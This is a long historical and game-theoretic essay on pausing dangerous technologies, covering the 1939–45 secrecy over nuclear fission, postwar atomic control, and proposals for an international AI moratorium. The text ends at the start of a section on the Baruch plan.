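# Holding back dangerous technologies until they are judged ready: the historical precedents, government takeover, and advanced AI

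## What holding a technology back involves

Scientists, companies and governments have agreed several times to pause work on a technology they thought dangerous, or to continue it in secret, until someone judged it safe to go further. In 1939, physicists began trying to keep results on uranium fission out of journals. Biologists postponed certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed something similar for the most capable AI systems. This history bears on whether people who could build something dangerous can agree to wait, and on what happens when a government steps in.

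### Terms

A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed temporary stop to a defined kind of work. Publication restraint is a weaker measure, in which researchers continue the work but withhold the results. This can keep knowledge from a rival, but it does not prevent laboratory accidents. Researchers also lose credit for results they withhold. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that a journal could preserve that credit by checking a result, announcing that it exists without giving details, and recording who got there first.

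The release condition specifies what must be shown or decided before the restrained work may resume, and by whom. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, along with strong public support, as quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe. Neither phrase specifies who decides whether the condition has been met. Anyone can check whether a fixed end date has passed, but the date arrives even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

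Defection means doing the restrained work, openly or secretly, while others hold back. Verification is how the parties check that nobody is defecting, and its difficulty depends heavily on the technology. A half-built nuclear power station is hard to mistake for anything else, but Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

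Verification is easier where there is a bottleneck, a scarce input through which someone can control the work. Enriched uranium is one, and research funding can be another. For AI, the usual candidate is specialised chips. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would track chip production closely and gather every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. But a bottleneck helps only while the input stays scarce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that better algorithms could sharply cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so its proposed treaty restricts some research as well as chips.

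### Degrees of government involvement

Governments have many options between watching a technology and owning it. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay on how Washington might come to control AI companies, sorts the options into thirteen groups, many with precedents in other industries. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, treats the formal seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum. Most of the options fall into six degrees of control.

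| Degree | What the government does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives its view and leaves the decision to the developer | Under a US order of June 2026, AI companies may show officials a new model before release but need no approval |
| Funding rules | Attaches conditions to public money | From 2014 the US withheld new federal funds from certain experiments on dangerous viruses |
| Licensing | Requires its approval for an activity or product | The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it |
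| Compulsory secrecy | Forbids people to disclose what they know | The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows officials to bar an inventor from publishing a patent application |
| Legal monopoly | Reserves the work to itself by law | No private party in the US may develop nuclear weapons |
| Ownership | Holds the facilities and directs the work | The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs |

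Under licensing, private developers continue to develop the technology, and the government rules on what they submit. Government takeover goes further by giving the state the power to decide whether and how anyone develops the technology. The state can take this power through ownership, legal monopoly, compulsory secrecy, or direct command, as the War Industries Board did when it directed American factories during the First World War.

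The history of cryptography suggests that secrecy is a stronger measure than it looks beside the others. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, US officials classed cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" and used arms-export rules to hold back private development and use until 1996. They did not need to own a software company to do this. The Cairo Review makes the same distinction between control and ownership for AI. It argues that governments and companies are contesting who decides that a model is safe enough to release, and that a state can win that authority without changing who owns the companies.

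Governments can later loosen their control over a technology. Nuclear technology began as a government programme. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts how private firms were later allowed to take part under strict regulation, though weapons remained off limits to them.

### Why each side races

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show the value of each outcome to each developer, with A's first.

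| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. The result doesn't depend on mistrust, because A would still race for the higher payoff even if it knew for certain that B would pause. Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, first ran it as an experiment in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

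The game changes if the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because racing alone is dangerous to the racer too. If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race. Each developer now wants to match the other, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race. This is called the trust game, or the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

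If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a version in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, and the same calculation then gives a threshold of one in nine. The more two rivals stand to lose by racing, the less sure each has to be that the other will pause. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could survive imperfect verification.

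In the trust game, verification may be enough. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they give each side reason to believe that the other is holding back, which is all that either lacked. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would only confirm to A that it can take advantage of B, so the agreement also needs penalties. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *d*, and the racer then loses *F*. Racing alone is now worth 4 − *dF*, which falls below 3 when *dF* exceeds 1. A penalty of 2 therefore requires a detection probability above 50 percent, while a penalty of 10 requires one above 10 percent. Mutual racing is still stable, however. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into the trust game, in which the two sides must trust each other enough to start holding back.

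Parties to a pause can deter cheating without fines or sanctions if they can detect it early and resume work in time to deny the cheater a lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between two countries that relies on this threat, and finds that the time available to respond shrinks. Both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret programme could make the same progress in less time. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but under six months after two years of it. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more, and by month 19 it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about month 32. These figures come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the same mechanism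 would affect any pause during which the resource that limits progress keeps growing.

Monitoring can harm a country's security as well as cost money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival also expose military secrets to it. Katzke and Futerman discuss this argument and expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, since such a project would stand out from civilian AI, but Korzekwa's remark about search engines suggests otherwise.

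Whether a real rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends largely on how dangerous the players believe the technology to be. Grace shows this with a toy model. Each player has ten units of wealth, building the technology costs one, and a sole builder takes everything the other has. If either player builds, there is some chance that both are destroyed. When that chance is 50 percent, building alone has an expected value of −1, against 0 if nobody builds, so neither wants to go first. But a player whose rival is already building expects −6 by joining in and −10 by abstaining. Under the same rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a trust game when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody should build, whatever the rival does. Grace made up the stakes, so the exact percentages mean little. But the same two rivals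 can still be in any of the three situations, and a government that doubts the danger will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that fears the danger will think it is in a trust game.

Katzke and Futerman classify the AI race as a trust game, but their argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments are rational and well informed about what superintelligence would do. Roussel and colleagues treat the perceived harm from losing control as a variable and conclude more cautiously that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing. Unlike the two-developer example, their model also allows one rival to be ahead of the other. The temptation to sprint is strongest when the rivals are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races anyway because it sees a small chance to overtake.

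### Choosing the cases, and the ones that leave no trace

The historical evidence comes from eight episodes: the secrecy over fission, the American atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, the pause on recombinant DNA, the dealings between academic cryptographers and the US National Security Agency, the pauses on research that makes flu viruses more transmissible, the restraint on heritable genome editing, and the current restraint on mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules). Each involves an identifiable group, a deliberate attempt at restraint and an outcome that historians can describe, although the outcome for mirror bacteria is still provisional.

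Those criteria favour restraint that people argued about in public, because researchers who declare a moratorium leave letters and minutes behind, while an engineer who quietly shelves an idea usually does not. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes this difficulty and lists technologies that somebody could have pursued but did not. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet precursor of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas has put the working list at about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation. Maas still suspects an undercount, because people remember failures of arms control better than technologies that were never built, and later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

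The opposite mistake, counting a project as restraint when it was dropped for other reasons, is just as easy to make. Maas accepts that the people in charge sometimes thought a project unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and some entries on the list may be examples. The essay attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring. The limits of early batteries seem at least as good an explanation. A list with unknown omissions and doubtful entries cannot show how often restraint succeeds, and neither can eight well-documented episodes. The episodes are better suited to showing how particular arrangements held or failed.

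AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to exclude cases where people simply had no interest in a technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not directly fall on them. This is a demanding test. A developer in the trust game pauses partly for its own safety, but a case qualifies for the project only if the lone racer's payoff of 4 was really available and something other than self-preservation stopped the race.

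AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases as investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering shows the clearest sign of suppressed interest. Climate scientists long treated research on cooling the planet with aerosols as taboo. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

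The potential benefits were very large in all three cases. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But a benefit to the world does not by itself tempt any particular actor to pursue a technology. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives during the covid pandemic, though it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who stood to gain to be the main reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI may be a harder test, since Korzekwa expects developers to capture its value more easily than anyone could have with geoengineering or nuclear power.

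## Physicists and the secrecy of nuclear fission, 1939–1945

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium atom in two. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split more atoms, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction. If each fission releases an average of ν neutrons and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission, each generation has *k* = ν*f* times as many fissions as the last. The reaction keeps going only if *k* is at least 1. With *k* = 2, about 80 generations would split a kilogram of uranium.

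At the start of 1939, nobody knew ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission. If it was below 1, no reactor or bomb could work. If it was 2, at least half the neutrons had to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction; if it was 3.5, fewer than a third had to. It was hard to measure because physicists had to distinguish the few neutrons released by fission from the many they had fired in to cause it. Anyone who read the published value could skip that work and start seeking government funding.

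Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anyone could measure one. In 1934 he applied for a patent on a chain reaction, though he didn't know which element would sustain it, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), says that Szilard never expected a patent to stop German scientists and mainly wanted British officials to take an interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, published a longer study of Szilard by Grace. The summary in MIRI's *New report* leaves his motive open and concludes that the patent neither hid the technology nor interested the military. Szilard gave up on the idea and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the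 patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

He had also sketched a secrecy agreement as early as 1935, under which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the fullest account of the campaign, describes a cool response from leading British physicists. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true at the time, and his patent made them suspect that he was after money.

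### Letters and cables, 1939

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, without a job but with friends at Columbia University. The leading nuclear physicist there was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy. Szilard sent word through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, that any work on chain reactions ought to stay secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" According to Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent isn't remote if it might kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both meant to be conservative, but that Fermi understood this as playing down an unproven idea and he himself understood it as assuming the worst and preparing for it.

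On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a group in Paris that was likely to try the same experiments. He mentioned bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but made no definite request, saying only that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, about his own fission work and a job for another refugee, and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and on 18 March the Paris group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

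Columbia had the same result by then. Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the neutrons on 3 March, Fermi's group had confirmed them by another method, and the two groups estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority view, and the journal agreed to wait. When they learned of the Paris announcement, Fermi concluded that no secret remained. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also argued that Joliot would eventually have to join them in withholding results, because Columbia could read the Paris papers without revealing its own work.

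That argument supports withholding publication but would not support a halt to research. A laboratory that keeps working in secret gives up only credit, while one that stops work also falls behind. Fermi was not persuaded, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to build a wider agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, cabled a proposal to Hans Halban, a friend in Joliot's group. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing "until it is certain that no harmful consequences to be feared". Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. As in the recent proposals for AI, the release condition did not specify who would decide that it had been met. The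 scheme would not have slowed experiments in those countries, and Szilard was looking for money to speed up his own. He and his friends wanted to keep the knowledge from Germany, and they had no plan to wait until the technology was safe.

Many physicists agreed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. John Tate also joined. He edited the *Physical Review*, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide anything important from military experts. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) records his view that spring: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He went along anyway and drafted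 a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing.

Joliot refused, and Weart reconstructs his group's reasons from later recollections. Joliot believed in open science, and the group thought bombs were many years away but industrial reactors much closer. To raise money for reactors, they needed to publish first. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, its promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and a letter from Bohr or Fermi might have persuaded the group. The group also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany even if every laboratory cooperated.

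In a cable of 5 April, the Paris group called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard replied that Roberts had found a different and harmless kind of neutron, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he thought it best to publish now. In a letter of 19 April, he told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

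Pegram had meanwhile decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because of another mistake. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois about the Columbia experiments and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about them, he concluded that the secret was out. Pegram and Joliot were each reacting partly to a leak that had not happened. The participants had no reliable way to check who knew about the work, or to distinguish a breach from a colleague keeping the agreement.

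Officials reacted to the April paper within days. According to Badash and colleagues, a German physicist wrote to the education ministry, which called a conference for 29 April, and the official in charge banned exports of uranium compounds. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote separately to the War Office about an explosive. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson's concern led a minister to ask for whatever uranium Belgium could sell. Soviet physicists also took up the subject. Weart concludes that the campaign for secrecy came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

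"Disastrously" is probably too strong, because newspapers had been writing about atomic explosions since January and two groups had independently found the neutrons released by fission within weeks of each other. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a calculation that uranium could explode. A pact that included the Paris physicists could have delayed official interest, perhaps by months, but Germany had physicists who could have made the measurement themselves.

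### Gregory Breit's committee

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans kept publishing, and Szilard went back to persuading people one at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a reactor and talked Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, into holding back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested that young physicists should get extra pay for results they could not publish. In April 1940 he raised secrecy with the government's small committee on uranium, and an admiral there suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

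The most important result that spring came from Anderson and Fermi. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that graphite absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but complied when Pegram made the same request. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay it, implying that an official secrecy programme already existed.

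His methods could not reach people who did not see the danger. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not connected it with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

| Finding | Who made it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons (March 1939) | Groups in Paris and at Columbia | Published |
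| Estimates of the number of neutrons per fission (April 1939) | The same groups | Published |
| A uranium and graphite reactor should work (February 1940) | Szilard | Withheld |
| Graphite absorbs very few neutrons (spring 1940) | Anderson and Fermi | Withheld |
| A few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb (spring 1940) | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain | Withheld |
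| A reactor would make a new element capable of fission (May 1940) | Turner | Withheld |
| Uranium turns into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium (June 1940) | McMillan and Abelson | Published |

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more reliable method. He had a seat on the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, and proposed a committee to review papers before publication. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, journal editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about. He usually circulated it to a handful of physicists and chemists, then told the editor whether to print it. The group could also restrict a sensitive paper to a few readers. Breit promised that authors would eventually see their work in print, with its original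 date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Letters from Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley reporting the discovery of plutonium, for example, were published after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

The system was voluntary, and Smyth judges it very successful. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals covering every field related to defence had agreed to take part within a year. Academic cryptographers later faced a similar prepublication review.

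Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He worked through journal editors, and a few editors could stop papers by hundreds of physicists, including those who, like McMillan and Abelson, did not realise what they had found. He also had an official position, which the Paris group had thought Szilard lacked. And he did not need foreign physicists to agree, because France was collapsing, British physicists had already stopped publishing on fission, and an American committee did not have to meet Joliot's condition that every laboratory join.

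The war was probably the main reason physicists accepted Breit's review procedure. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Weart dates Breit's proposal to around the beginning of June 1940, as France was falling, but Smyth dates it to April, before the German invasion. If Smyth is right, the fall of France helps to explain why editors complied but not why Breit acted. On either date, the review system was ready when fear of Germany made physicists willing to use it.

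### The effect on Germany and the Soviet Union

The withheld graphite measurement is the best evidence that secrecy slowed a rival. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it for a working reactor. Weart suggests that publishing the American value might have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water too, and the British followed them.

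Later historians have questioned how much the measurement mattered. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that army researchers learned that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, but still preferred heavy water because very pure graphite would cost too much. A reactor would also have been only a first step toward a bomb. The American bomb project eventually cost about $2 billion, and *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt anything on that scale. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

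Those reasons may be partly connected to the secrecy. A German team with a working reactor in 1942 would have had a stronger case for funding, so a slow start could have contributed to the decision not to build a bomb. But the evidence supports only the claim that secrecy removed one possible route to an earlier German reactor.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to a biographical note by Scientific Russia, he concluded from their absence that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one. The censorship was easy to detect, because American institutions had announced it publicly and a wartime item in TIME mentioned that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

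Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that arrived soon after the German invasion of June 1941 and revealed large British and American efforts, so Flerov's letter was not what first alerted it. Spies later supplied many details of the bomb, and journal editors could not have prevented that. Breit's committee could keep technical results out of print, but it could not hide that physicists had stopped publishing, which was useful information for anyone deciding whether to begin a bomb project.

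Secrecy also prevented the two sides from reassuring each other. Szilard knew little about German work and planned for the worst. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. There were no inspections of the kind that might stabilise a trust game, and Germany had no safe way to show its enemies that it had given up. The American project did not slow down.

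### From a scientists' secret to an army secret

Szilard wanted government involvement from the start. In the summer of 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, a fellow refugee, asked Albert Einstein to help keep the Belgian Congo's uranium out of German hands. Szilard then drafted Einstein's letter of 2 August to President Roosevelt. An economist with access to the White House delivered it in October, and Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards.

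The committee moved slowly. At its first meeting an army colonel told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely replied that perhaps the army's budget could then be cut, and the colonel agreed to a small sum for graphite. The money, $6,000, did not arrive until early 1940. That February Szilard submitted his reactor paper to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay it. He had spent a year asking colleagues to keep quiet, but he now used the threat of publication to get the government's attention. Einstein warned the White House, through the same economist, that the paper would appear unless someone held it up.

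Wellerstein disputes the common account, repeated in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that traces the atomic bomb to Einstein's letter. The spending figures support him. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, according to Smyth, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. The decisive push came from Britain, where a committee had concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs did not pass on the British committee's report. A British visitor eventually persuaded Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the new civilian agency for war research, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bush took fission research away from Briggs's committee and expanded it. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over, and the work became the Manhattan Project.

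As the government took over fission research, it also took control of secrecy, including the practice, begun by physicists, of reviewing papers for security. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift between 1939 and 1943 from self-censorship by individuals to censorship by journals, then by civilian officials under the OSRD, and finally by the army. Under the army's compartmentalisation policy, which Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes as strict, workers received only the information they needed for their part of the project.

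Szilard noticed the change early. Briggs at first wanted to leave him and Fermi out of a committee meeting in the spring of 1940 because the subject was secret. They attended, but in June Briggs dissolved an advisory group that included them because he feared that Congress might object to spending public money on advice from people who were not long-standing citizens.

By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, which removed the original reason for the secrecy. In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They did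 not think secrecy could protect the United States for long, and estimated that other nations might need only three or four years to catch up.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signatories could not appeal to the public, which did not know the bomb existed, so they sent the petition through army channels, but it never reached Truman. When Szilard tried to publish it after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the army told him it was secret.

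Physicists themselves disagreed about how the bomb should be used. A panel of four who advised the government, including Fermi and Lawrence, reported in June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Bush kept his access to senior officials and pressed the Secretary of War to plan for international control. In a report that Langosco (2022) discusses in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilard and others failed to affect decisions about the bomb because they were not the ones making them. Langosco accepts a weaker claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with. Bush's case fits the weaker claim somewhat better, since he could not decide how the bomb would be used either, but he could put his arguments to the people who would.

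Most of the people who set up the secrecy expected it to be temporary. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers, and according to Wellerstein, even the army's planners thought most restrictions would end soon after the war. Instead, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

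## The American atomic monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1950

When the war ended, the army still ran the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and Congress had to decide who should control them. War Department lawyers drafted a bill that gave the military a large role. Scientists from the wartime laboratories campaigned against it, and it failed. A rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon became law on 1 August 1946.

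### The Atomic Energy Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The commission became the sole owner of every plant able to produce enough fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium) for a bomb. It also took ownership of all fissile material in the country and had to compensate the previous owners. Companies needed a licence to transfer uranium ore once it had been mined, and inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

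The secrecy rules were just as sweeping. McMahon's first draft tried to leave basic science free and restrict only techniques, but legislators could not find a workable line between them. In early 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for tight control. The final law covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. In March 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe at the commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had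 already printed.

The law also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 and 1944 to work together on atomic energy during and after the war. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took the agreements to cover only basic science, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The law then made broader cooperation illegal. Britain built its own bomb anyway and tested it in October 1952.

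Under the Act, the United States could not share information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. This release condition specified who would decide, which the physicists' 1939 proposal had not done. Congress never made the declaration. Instead, it loosened the law in 1951, allowing the president to share some information with other countries, and again in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act.

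The 1954 Act let private companies build and own nuclear reactors under licence and gave them access to more of the secret information they needed. It also supported exports of reactor technology. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 law assumed that help with a reactor was also help with a bomb, while the 1954 law relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting material to weapons. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and it continued to own all fissile material until 1964.

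### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

While Congress debated domestic control, American officials were considering whether to give up the monopoly. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed the next month. To prepare an American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. Its members included Vannevar Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The most influential was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

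The consultants first looked for a way to make inspections work, but concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard". A country that wants nuclear power needs most of the same mines, refineries and reactors as one that wants bombs, so inspectors would have to follow uranium from the mine to the finished product and judge at each stage what the owner meant to do with it. They would need to know as much as the best researchers, but few good scientists would want a career as a kind of policeman. A large force of foreign inspectors would also cause friction, and the consultants expected Americans to dislike it as much as anyone.

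Their deepest objection was that inspectors could report on an arms race but would do little to reduce the reasons for it. If every country ran its own plants, each would know that its neighbours could build a bomb quickly, and this fear could itself cause a country to start a secret programme.

The report proposed to remove those reasons by dividing nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run the dangerous ones, such as uranium mines and the reactors that made plutonium, and would also research weapons. Countries and companies could do the safe work, such as making radioactive materials for medicine, under licence and with light inspection. The consultants rejected a monopoly over all nuclear work because that would disrupt so much industry that governments might refuse to join.

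This division would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could own uranium mines, any national uranium mine would break the agreement, and inspectors would have to find it but not work out what the ore was for. The Authority would also do leading research, which would attract good scientists and help its staff notice new routes to a bomb.

The division rested partly on the consultants' mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it usable in a power station but not in a bomb, and then safely hand it to national operators. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI, note that denaturing fuel in this way was not technically possible. Some activities on the safe list were therefore dangerous by the report's own standard.

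The report proposed no punishments. If a country seized the Authority's plants, the consultants expected it to need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war with it. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. Acheson called the plan a warning device. Like Gan's proposed AI pause, it depended on countries having enough time to respond after a breach was detected.

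Acheson's committee worried more about the period before the system was complete. The US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Bush feared that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The committee therefore made the consultants add a section on how to hand over information and plants in stages. The consultants disliked this because they thought it implied distrust of the Soviet Union before negotiations had begun. The final report did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs.

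### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

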